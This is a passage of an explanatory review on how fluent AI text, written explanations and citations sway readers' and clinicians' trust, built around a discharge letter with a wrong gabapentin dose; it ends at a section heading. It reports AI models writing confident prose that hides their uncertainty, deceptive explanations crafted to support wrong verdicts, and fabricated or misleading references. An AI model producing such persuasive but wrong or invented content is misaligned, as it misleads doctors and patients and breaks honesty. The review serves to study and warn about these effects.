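Knowing a subject well, as doctors know doses, may not stop a false statement about it from seeming truer when it is repeated. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio and colleagues, 2015) tested psychologists' long-held assumption that it would, using a quiz after the experiment to establish what each participant knew. Repetition made false statements, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, seem truer even to participants who knew the right answer.

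Fazio and colleagues proposed a model in which people first judge whether a statement is true by how easily they process it, and consult their knowledge only if that doesn't decide the question. On this view, a doctor could know that Mrs Hale's gabapentin dose is too high, answer an exam question about it correctly, and still miss the error in a letter. Psychologists are still re-examining the model, most recently in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025).

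*Competing cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) reports contrary evidence from two similar experiments, in which older adults relied on their knowledge and repetition swayed them only on subjects they knew little about. If a lifetime of general knowledge protects people in this way, decades of prescribing might too. Ye and colleagues also note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible claims seem true. But the errors that matter in a discharge letter are seldom implausible. The wrong dose in Mrs Hale's letter is the ordinary dose, which her doctor has probably written hundreds of times.

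### When good writing took knowledge

Treating ease as a sign of truth is more reasonable than these experiments suggest. Silva and colleagues point out that people mostly pass on what they believe and that a fact has one true version and many false ones, so a claim someone hears repeatedly is more likely to be true than a rival they have heard once. People can also unlearn the habit. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants judged easy statements and learned after each one whether they had been right. The true statements were always in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours. Afterwards, participants took faintness as a sign of truth. Silva and colleagues found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse in this way than the link between colour and truth, perhaps because a lifetime of experience supports the link with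 repetition.

Readers had a similar reason to trust good writing. The letter says, "Because her kidney function is reduced, we started gabapentin cautiously." A doctor who writes this has almost certainly thought about the kidneys when choosing the dose, so a family doctor could reasonably take the sentence as evidence that the dose was right. But the language model wrote the same sentence when no one had adjusted the dose.

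Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, describe this in terms of costly signalling, an idea from economics and biology. A signal is informative if it is easy to produce for people who have some quality and too hard to fake for those who don't. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the signal separates the two groups. Polished prose used to work this way, if imperfectly, since it took education and editing. When anyone can produce it with almost no effort, the two groups look the same, which economists call a pooling equilibrium.

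Suppose that 50 of 100 letters come from doctors who know the case well and 50 from doctors who don't. If 40 letters from the first group and 10 from the second read smoothly, a smooth letter has an 80% chance (40 in 50) of coming from a doctor who knows the case. If all 100 letters read smoothly, that chance drops to 50%, which is what the reader would have guessed without opening the letter. A reader who still assumes 80% is 30 percentage points too confident.

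The polish of a particular sentence won't help the reader find its errors. AI-written letters are not necessarily less accurate than doctors' letters, and trusting a model that is usually right may still be sensible. But polish was never very good evidence about details, since a doctor who writes well can still copy a dose from the wrong line of the chart.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 81 people recruited online, excluding anyone with expert knowledge of the topics. Each person read three short academic summaries, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated their truth from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true. Others were polished fabrications that mentioned a "Hua Dynasty" or a molecule called "Theanine-B". Each person saw one summary as plain text, one under a banner labelling it AI-generated, and one beside a panel showing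 how many of its claims had been verified. The researchers set the panel by hand so that it was always correct.

| | Fabricated summaries | True summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

With plain text, participants rated the invented content slightly higher than the factual content, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". Zhang and colleagues call this the fluency trap.

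The experiment is weaker evidence for the trap than the name suggests. Every summary was polished, so the experiment can't show whether people would have believed the same fabrications less if they had been clumsily written. The true summary in plain text was always the one about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha, so the topics may explain part of the result. People who know nothing about a subject and can't look anything up would also struggle to tell fact from fiction in any style. The experiment does support the second half of the signalling argument, that smooth text gives a lay reader no way to tell a true summary from a false one.

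### The confidence that gets lost in the wording

A language model often has information about its reliability that doesn't appear in its text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities are a fairly good guide to how often it is right, but the person asking normally sees only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured what readers lose by not seeing the probabilities.

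The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each person 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the model's ordinary explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

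Steyvers and colleagues assessed these estimates in two ways. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

Calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between average confidence and share correct)

If a reader is 90% confident in each of ten answers and six are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy at that confidence level is 30 percentage points. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the overall error was about 29 points, both for participants who thought they knew the subject and for those who didn't. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because participants overestimated how often the models were right.

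Discrimination is whether someone is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The researchers measured it by the area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5.

| | Model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The participants did little better than guessing, and slightly worse than the Epic Sepsis Model's 0.63 at its own task.

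Of the two results, the one on discrimination is easier to apply elsewhere. The researchers chose questions that covered the models' full range of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually correct would overestimate its accuracy on these questions however the answers sounded. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model's own probabilities could do it moderately well. Part of the reason is surely that they didn't know the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to pick an answer, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

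Any doctor who reads Mrs Hale's risk score of 0.31 learns that deterioration is possible but unlikely. Her letter, however, gives the date of her fall, the antibiotic course and the gabapentin dose in the same tone, though a model might have had much better grounds for some of these than for others. Steyvers and colleagues didn't compare prose with a displayed probability, so the idea that doctors would judge the dose better with one beside it is an inference.

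### Length and tone

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Each response opened with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for short ones, and about nine for answers alone.

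Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident when the explanations were long. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so they became more willing to believe both. The area under the curve for telling the two apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference between these scores.

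Ease of reading alone does not explain this effect, because a 115-word explanation is harder to read than a nine-word answer and so should have lowered confidence. Steyvers and colleagues think people read superficially and took length as a sign of quality. The long explanations also contained more reasons, which may themselves have persuaded people. An experiment on peer reviews that the researchers cite better separates length from content. Its readers found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same.

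Tone had a strong effect too. For all three models, people were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure". So readers do pay attention to expressed doubt. The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's real confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two already matched. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models.

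Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Even when they knew that an answer was doubtful, they didn't know which other answer was right. A doctor who learns that a dose is doubtful, however, can look at the prescription chart.

If models have usable information about their own reliability, it is odd that their writing doesn't reflect it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, developers train models on people's choices between alternative answers, and people tend to choose longer and more detailed ones, so the training may reward text that is more convincing than it should be. Second, a model may write an answer and then produce whatever justification best fits it. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, and all three models tested are now old, so newer ones may express doubt differently.

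A smaller study, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), complicates the findings on length. The researchers asked 24 professionals to check 15 of GPT-5's answers to questions from a standard test of critical thinking. Each answer gave some reasoning and ended with a yes or no. In seven of them, the researchers had kept the reasoning but changed the conclusion to make it wrong.

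| Length of the answer | Wrong answers correctly rejected (95% confidence interval) | Right answers correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 71% |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues have only weak evidence, from seven wrong answers, for a possible sweet spot at medium length, where there is enough reasoning to check but not enough to overwhelm. They sorted the answers into thirds by length afterwards rather than setting the lengths in advance, so each third had only two or three wrong answers on average, and a single glaring contradiction among the medium ones could have produced the peak. The confidence intervals also overlap. The results don't show that longer is worse either, since people did about as badly with short answers as with long ones.

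The participants' poor overall performance is more telling, because they caught fewer of the wrong answers than a coin toss would have. Readers could find the flaw without any outside knowledge, since the conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it, and some participants did remark on a "switch at the end". Mrs Hale's letter contradicts itself in a similar way. However, the study had no group that answered the questions without AI, so participants may have missed some of the wrong answers because the questions were hard.

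### Ease by itself

Length, tone and content tend to change together in AI text, and experiments that vary one of them usually also change how easy the text is to read. Older research comes closer to isolating style. People find a claim more believable when it rhymes, according to work that Silva and colleagues cite. In Oppenheimer's 2006 experiments, the best known on whether easy text makes its author seem expert, readers judged writers as less intelligent when their text used needlessly long words. Both results fit the idea that easy text seems truer and its author more expert, but they come from rhymes and student essays, which are very different from hospital letters.

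Most research on AI text has observed people relying on style but has not varied the style. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated several models' answers over three rounds of increasingly dense tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass. They also conflated qualities they were supposed to rate separately, such as correctness and relevance. A tired doctor reading a long discharge summary could plausibly do the same. But denser tasks are also harder to check, so evaluators would miss more errors even if the answers were badly written.

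A direct test would give clinicians the same claims in smooth and awkward versions, matched for length and expressed confidence, and count how many wrong claims they accepted in each. None of these experiments did that, and in most, lay readers judged single statements or short answers that they could not check.

The result might also depend on what else the clinicians had been reading. Wänke and Hansen (2015) review evidence that ease affects judgement mainly when it contrasts with something harder. Nearly all the experiments on repetition provide that contrast by mixing old and new claims. In the few that Ye and colleagues found where each person saw only one kind, the effect was 0.17 (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.61). A fluent AI draft may therefore be most persuasive when the rest of the record is in ward shorthand, and less so once every note in the hospital reads as easily.

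## Do written reasons make people follow wrong advice more often?

Few studies of AI text have varied only its style. Other experiments keep an AI's prediction the same and change only what people see beside it. If people accept wrong predictions more often when a few sentences of reasons appear underneath, those sentences must be the cause. This design can't separate the effect of fluent wording from the effect of the reasons themselves, but a doctor reading a draft gets both together.

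Written explanations, which give the reasons for a prediction or answer in ordinary sentences, could either reduce overreliance or increase it. If an AI outputs only "pneumonia", a doctor has to check the whole X-ray to verify it. If the output also mentions a shadow at the base of the left lung, the doctor can look there and may find that the lung is clear. But the same sentence could reassure a doctor who doesn't look closely.

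### Eighty chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test with clinicians. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students judged an AI's suggestions about chest X-rays. The researchers wanted people who had trained in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, since this group is most likely to use such a tool.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. Every X-ray came with a short description of the patient and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether the finding was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion appeared alone in one block and came with a heat map, a written explanation or both in the others. A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the explanations, so they sounded like a colleague's report. Participants believed they were working with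 four different AIs, but a single model made all the predictions. The researchers chose cases so that its predictions were right 70% of the time.

Three experienced radiologists rated the accuracy of the explanations and the suggestions separately, because one can be right when the other is wrong. For example, a text can correctly describe a hazy patch in the lung but give the wrong diagnosis.

When the suggestion was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points lower than with text and heat maps together, or about one extra mistake for every 14 wrong suggestions. Text did the most harm when it was largely accurate but the suggestion was wrong. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw only the suggestion. Mrs Hale's letter is such a case, since her kidney function really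 is reduced and only the dose is wrong.

The same readiness to agree helped participants when the AI's suggestion was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, their accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with heat maps, and 5.7 points higher than with text and heat maps together. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave written reasons, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

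Participants gave the text the best average rank of the four conditions. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. They were probably reading the text, since they spent about 43 seconds on each X-ray with it and 36 seconds with the suggestion alone.

These results support the claim that prose invites overreliance, but less clearly than they first appear to. Testing the claim requires comparing text with a bare prediction. When the advice was wrong, Kayser and colleagues found a significant difference between the two only in cases where the text was largely accurate. The other differences are between text and heat maps, which participants distrusted. The p-values were below 0.05 before correction for the number of comparisons, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number.

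The combined condition also doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that prose makes readers less critical, because participants who saw the same kind of text with a heat map caught more of the errors. Perhaps they could check the text against the map and notice a problem if, for example, the text mentioned the left lung but the map highlighted the right shoulder.

Earlier studies of clinicians are loosely consistent with this. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), all three doctors tested agreed with a suggested diagnosis more often when it came with a written explanation, but greater agreement is only a problem if the diagnosis is wrong. Two studies of skin cancer had more encouraging results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians saw an AI's diagnoses first without explanations, then with explanations that combined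 text and marked regions of the image. The explanations raised their trust and confidence. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations from a similar system than with its predictions alone. We would expect this if reasons help most when readers can compare them with something visible.

### Following more without doing better

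Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the AI explanations were meant to be. They recruited 320 people online and asked half of them to predict whether students would pass a class, and the other half whether people in an old US census earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants got no explanation. The rest got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. After each of the 20 test cases, participants learned whether their choice had been right.

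People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. With the extreme version, reliance fell back towards the level for the prediction alone, and people took much longer to decide. Its exaggerated and manipulative language may have made readers wary. Hospital letters are much closer in style to the neutral explanations, which reliably increased reliance.

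Accuracy did not change significantly in any condition, which is a little surprising, because following an AI that is usually right should normally help. When there are only two possible answers:

Accuracy = *p* × (share of right predictions followed) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong predictions rejected)

Suppose 70% of predictions are right, and an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often. Their accuracy gains 7 points from the right predictions and loses 3 from the wrong ones, so it rises by 4 points even though they are no better at telling good predictions from bad. For accuracy to stay flat, the increase in following would have to be more than twice as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

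Marusich and colleagues found signs that explanations increased reliance largely by making people follow wrong predictions. When participants saw only the prediction, they followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones, and adding explanations reduced that difference. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and their experiment could easily have missed a change in accuracy of a point or two. The experiment is good evidence that neutral prose makes lay people follow an AI more often, but weaker evidence that the increase comes mainly from wrong predictions.

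*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported a more benign result. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and written explanations made them more accurate. According to the paper, the explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more often, though the increase for wrong advice was small. Following an AI more often can raise accuracy when the AI is usually right. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications. They followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. A reader may be reassured in the same way when a letter's reason seems to fit its dose.

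Reasons led people to follow the AI more in both experiments, but only one showed any sign that the increase was concentrated on wrong advice. Kim and colleagues also found that written explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

### Reasons written before the answer, and after it

Many current language models generate a long passage of step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies usually show users a summary of it. A model can also write an explanation after the answer is fixed, which serves more to defend the answer than to record how the model reached it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared all three in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

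The researchers recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. Most participants couldn't solve the problems, but they knew enough science to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers, and one saw arguments both for and against each answer.

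| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper's figures don't support a conclusion as strong as the one in its abstract, which is that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the arguments for and against improve people's judgement. People accepted wrong answers almost exactly as often with a full trace as with no text. After-the-fact explanations raised that rate by less than 4 points, and with about 100 judgements behind each figure, chance could easily produce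 a difference twice as large. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, which shows how well they told them apart, was wider with every kind of text than with none.

The paper's own measure, false trust, supports the same conclusion. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was 47.3% for people who saw only the answers and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the other groups. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for bare answers to participants' limited knowledge. That is reasonable, but it also means that the text gave participants some of the help they needed. The arguments for and against look promising because people in that group accepted the fewest wrong answers, but that result comes from the same small sample.

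A model that had no part in producing the answers wrote the after-the-fact explanations. Yet participants rated 83% of these as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and when they didn't, 35.6% of the time. Readers seem to have responded to how satisfying an explanation was, even though the explanations they found most satisfying had the least connection to how the AI reached its answer.

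Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that step-by-step text makes a system look like a mind working through a problem, so people who also think AI is cleverer than they are start to defer to it. They point out that even a reasoning trace may not describe the process that produced the answer, and they recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. But reasons can be useful even when they don't show how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that Mrs Hale's kidney function is reduced, her doctor can check the blood test.

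### Radiologists who were not taken in

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from a study of specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. The radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

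The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The first was a short answer of about 63 words. The second was a step-by-step explanation of about 189 words leading to a single diagnosis. The third was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, about 209 words in total.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than colleagues without AI and 7.2 points higher than colleagues who saw the short answer. When the model was wrong, they gave its diagnosis about 30% of the time. Those who saw the short answer did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Tripling the amount of text did not make radiologists noticeably more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

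With the ranked list, however, radiologists gave the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The list also had written reasons and was about as long as the step-by-step version, so neither reasons nor length can explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so a radiologist may stop considering a sixth. They cite older research in which people who saw a diagram of possible causes failed to notice what it left out. If they are right, the argument for a wrong diagnosis is less dangerous than the impression that nothing is missing, and a discharge letter can lead to omission errors in the same way.

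This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in the chest X-ray study because changing the format also changed the model's answers. GPT-4 was right in 75% of cases with the short answer, 80% with step-by-step reasons and 65% with the first item on the list. Each format therefore gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and not all for the same patients. If the list contained more plausible mistakes, radiologists would have followed it more often whatever the layout. The step-by-step format kept its advantage over the other formats in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right, but it had no significant advantage when the analysis was limited to cases where every format was equally right or wrong. The short answer also included a few sentences of reasons in the published example, so the study is better evidence about the length of explanations than about whether having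 one matters.

Xu and colleagues tested an AI for skin disease that could explain its predictions in plain language, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that nearly 800 people took part, from lay people to primary care physicians. According to DHInsights, participants saw the AI's prediction alone, with a written explanation, or with images of similar skin conditions. For lay people, the written explanation improved accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13%, but it also made them more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Specific reasons may give readers more chances to notice a mistake.

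The clinicians were much harder to mislead than the lay people. MIT IMES reports that wrong advice did not mislead them, while Columbia DBMI says that the effect of the text decreased sharply with clinical training but did not disappear. The tasks may explain part of the difference. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* notes that lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, whereas clinicians listed the possible diagnoses for a skin condition. Writing a list may make people think harder about the alternatives than answering yes or no.

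Together with the chest X-ray results, this suggests that written reasons are most likely to mislead people who know enough to follow an argument but not enough to find its flaw. The doctors and students in the study by Kayser and colleagues had trained in reading X-rays but did not specialise in it. A family doctor reading a hospital specialist's letter is often in a similar position.

### False reasons and irrelevant ones

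If the reasons themselves persuade people, and not just the presence of text, good reasons should persuade more than bad ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied this with 1,192 Americans. Participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE". Others also saw a reason GPT-3 had written to fit the verdict. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

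| Effect of a wrong verdict on belief | Label alone | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines called true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines called false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The explanations made wrong verdicts clearly more persuasive, and this experiment had the largest sample of any of these. But the label alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect for both kinds of headline. AI can mislead people without written explanations, as it did when radiologists followed wrong mammogram grades.

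The explanations also gave readers what looked like evidence. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said that the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. A reader who believes the headline more after reading about the tour is responding sensibly to apparent evidence, although it is misleading, rather than to elegant writing.

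The logic of the explanations also mattered. Danry and colleagues separated explanations that would prove the verdict if they were true from those that wouldn't. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower with illogical explanations than with logical ones, a difference about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation. So readers paid some attention to whether the reasons supported the conclusion. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

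The paper's title refers to another result: deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones. This may have little to do with deception, because someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much when an honest AI agrees, but can raise it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. It is more worrying for doctors that people who said they knew a lot about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. However, people rated their own knowledge, and overconfident people may have rated theirs too highly.

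Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested reasons that added nothing. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* reports that they gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by either a good explanation, which gave a mechanism, or a bad one, which restated the finding in other words. Half of each kind also included a logically irrelevant reference to the brain.

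People without training found the explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain. *Idea Technology and Ideology*, which reviews this work and its follow-up studies, reports that the effect was especially strong for bad explanations. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they generally picked the good one, unless only the bad one mentioned the brain. Any mention of the brain was enough, even without technical jargon. Experts judged that the irrelevant neuroscience made the good explanations worse. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* defines the effect as occurring in people without advanced training.

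Mrs Hale's letter gives a similarly empty reason. Her poor kidney function is a good medical reason for caution, but it doesn't support the dose in the letter. Weisberg's results with experts suggest that a kidney specialist would find the sentence irritating, while a reader who knows less about kidneys might find it reassuring. But those experiments asked how satisfying people found explanations of real phenomena, and didn't test whether people would accept a false claim, such as a wrong dose. The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people tend to prefer longer explanations anyway.

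### Stories against statistics

Decades of research have not found narrative reliably more persuasive than statistics, which looks like an objection to the idea that people naturally believe prose more readily than numbers. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* reports that two reviews found narrative more persuasive, while an experiment and a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found statistics more persuasive. *Effects of Statistical and Narrative Health Claims on Consumer Food Product Evaluation* also describes mixed findings, including one study in which statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and narrative had more influence on intentions. *Vaccine communication* cites a meta-analysis of health narratives that found a small effect overall and no significant effect for narratives in print.

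The objection is weaker than it looks, because "narrative" in this research usually means a story about one person, such as a patient who recovered after a new treatment. The statistical message summarises what happened to many patients. Both are normally written in full sentences, so the experiments compare two kinds of evidence in prose rather than comparing prose with a bare number. A model's explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis is an argument from findings, without characters or a plot, and it may well contain statistics. Even if statistics had been more persuasive than stories in every one of these experiments, clinicians might still follow a risk score more readily with a written explanation beneath it.

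Research on persuasion gives a reason to expect modest effects. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reanalysed existing meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of the same message. For each design choice, it calculated the average effect and a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new experiment would probably fall. It concluded that such choices usually matter little and that nobody can count on them to work in a particular case, even when the circumstances look favourable. The experiments on written reasons fit that description fairly well. Adding an explanation moved people by several points in some experiments and not at all in others, and the direction was easier to predict for lay people than for specialists. These uneven results count against the claim that prose has a large and dependable effect on clinicians.

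### From a prediction to a letter

The baseline in these experiments was a bare prediction or a short answer, which is closer to a risk score than to a pop-up alert because it doesn't interrupt anyone and takes no effort to ignore. None of the experiments compared a drafted clinical document with an alert, so the results are better evidence about the effect of adding a paragraph of reasons to a score than about whether a letter misleads doctors more than an alert does.

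Participants also had to record an answer for every case, whereas a doctor reviewing a draft may never form their own opinion on the dose. Overreliance on drafts could therefore be worse than in these experiments, but the cause would be how the task is set up rather than persuasive writing.

In most of the experiments, people also had little to check the explanation against. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants couldn't solve, so that any effect had to come from the text. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier research suggesting that reliance depends less on whether people are given an explanation than on whether they can verify the claim independently. Mrs Hale's doctor, however, can open the prescription chart. An experiment could test whether the letter's reasons make doctors more or less likely to do so by recording how often they open the chart after reading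 drafts with and without reasons.

Alerts can include written reasons too. Mrs Hale's alert named her kidney impairment and showed her filtration rate, and a language model could expand this into a paragraph. If written reasons persuade clinicians, the longer alert should reduce overrides of false alarms as well as correct alerts, whereas reasons that mainly help clinicians judge should reduce overrides only when the alert is right.

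## What do citations do to a clinician's judgement when the answer is wrong?

A language model can also cite references for its reasons. Suppose Mrs Hale's doctor asks a chatbot how much gabapentin to start her on, and it answers 300 mg three times a day, with a numbered reference. That dose is too high for her, and the reference could be bad in three ways. It could be a fabricated citation, to a trial that nobody ran. It could be an unsupported citation, to a real trial of gabapentin that doesn't mention this dose. Or it could be a misleading citation, to a real guideline that does recommend 300 mg three times a day, but for people with healthy kidneys.

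The doctor can detect the fabricated citation by searching for its title in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The doctor has to open the paper and read the relevant part to detect the unsupported one. The guideline, however, seems to confirm the answer when the doctor opens it. The doctor will notice the problem only if they already know that kidney function matters, or if they read far enough to learn which patients the recommendation covers.

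*When fluency outpaces provenance* similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. It points out that a list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that. Checking the rest takes extra work after the reader already has a convenient answer.

### Papers that nobody wrote

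Early chatbots often invented references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Singh and Chandrasekhar, 2026) cites studies that found 29% to 47% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated. One of those studies, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, dates from 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

Newer models still invent references when they can't search the web. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned off web search in three chatbots in March 2026 and asked each for ten recent references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injury and stroke. They told the models not to make anything up. Two specialists looked for all 300 references in four databases and found that 85 (28%) did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.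 It also varied by topic. GPT-5.3 invented seven of its ten references on stubbornly high pressure in the skull, but none on controlling patients' temperature.

Models seem to fabricate a smaller share of references when they can search the web. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 recommendations in orthopaedic guidelines, with web search available. They classed 7.1% of its 2,736 references as fabricated. The true figure may be a little lower, because they counted papers missing from PubMed as fabricated. They also didn't record how often the chatbot searched. Companies have released newer models since these studies, so current rates may differ.

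Bernstein and colleagues also found that only 49% of the references were correct in every detail. Many of the errors, such as a wrong page number, would mislead nobody. Errors in identifiers, the codes that link a reference to a paper online, are more serious. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) checked 1,947 references from versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and found that the identifier was often wrong by only one digit, which was enough to link to a different real paper. Someone who clicks the link and sees a medical paper may look no further. Seifi and Seyfi found three fabricated references with working identifiers. But 54% of fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 14% of fully accurate ones, so a missing identifier is a modest warning sign.

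In the best-known case, the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report in May 2025 on chronic disease in children that cited studies that do not exist. Pastucha and colleagues write that several of these seemed to be AI fabrications and that White House officials appeared to play down the errors. Anyone preparing the report could have found the false references by searching for their titles, which suggests that people may skip even an easy check.

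Fabricated studies can get into clinical documents in the same way. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had models draft updates to a guideline on a type of lymphoma. The drafts looked plausible, but those by GPT cited 12 studies that did not exist and extracted the wrong study data in another 15 places. Searching for titles would expose the invented studies, but a reviewer would have to open the papers to find the wrong data.

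### Real papers that don't support the claim

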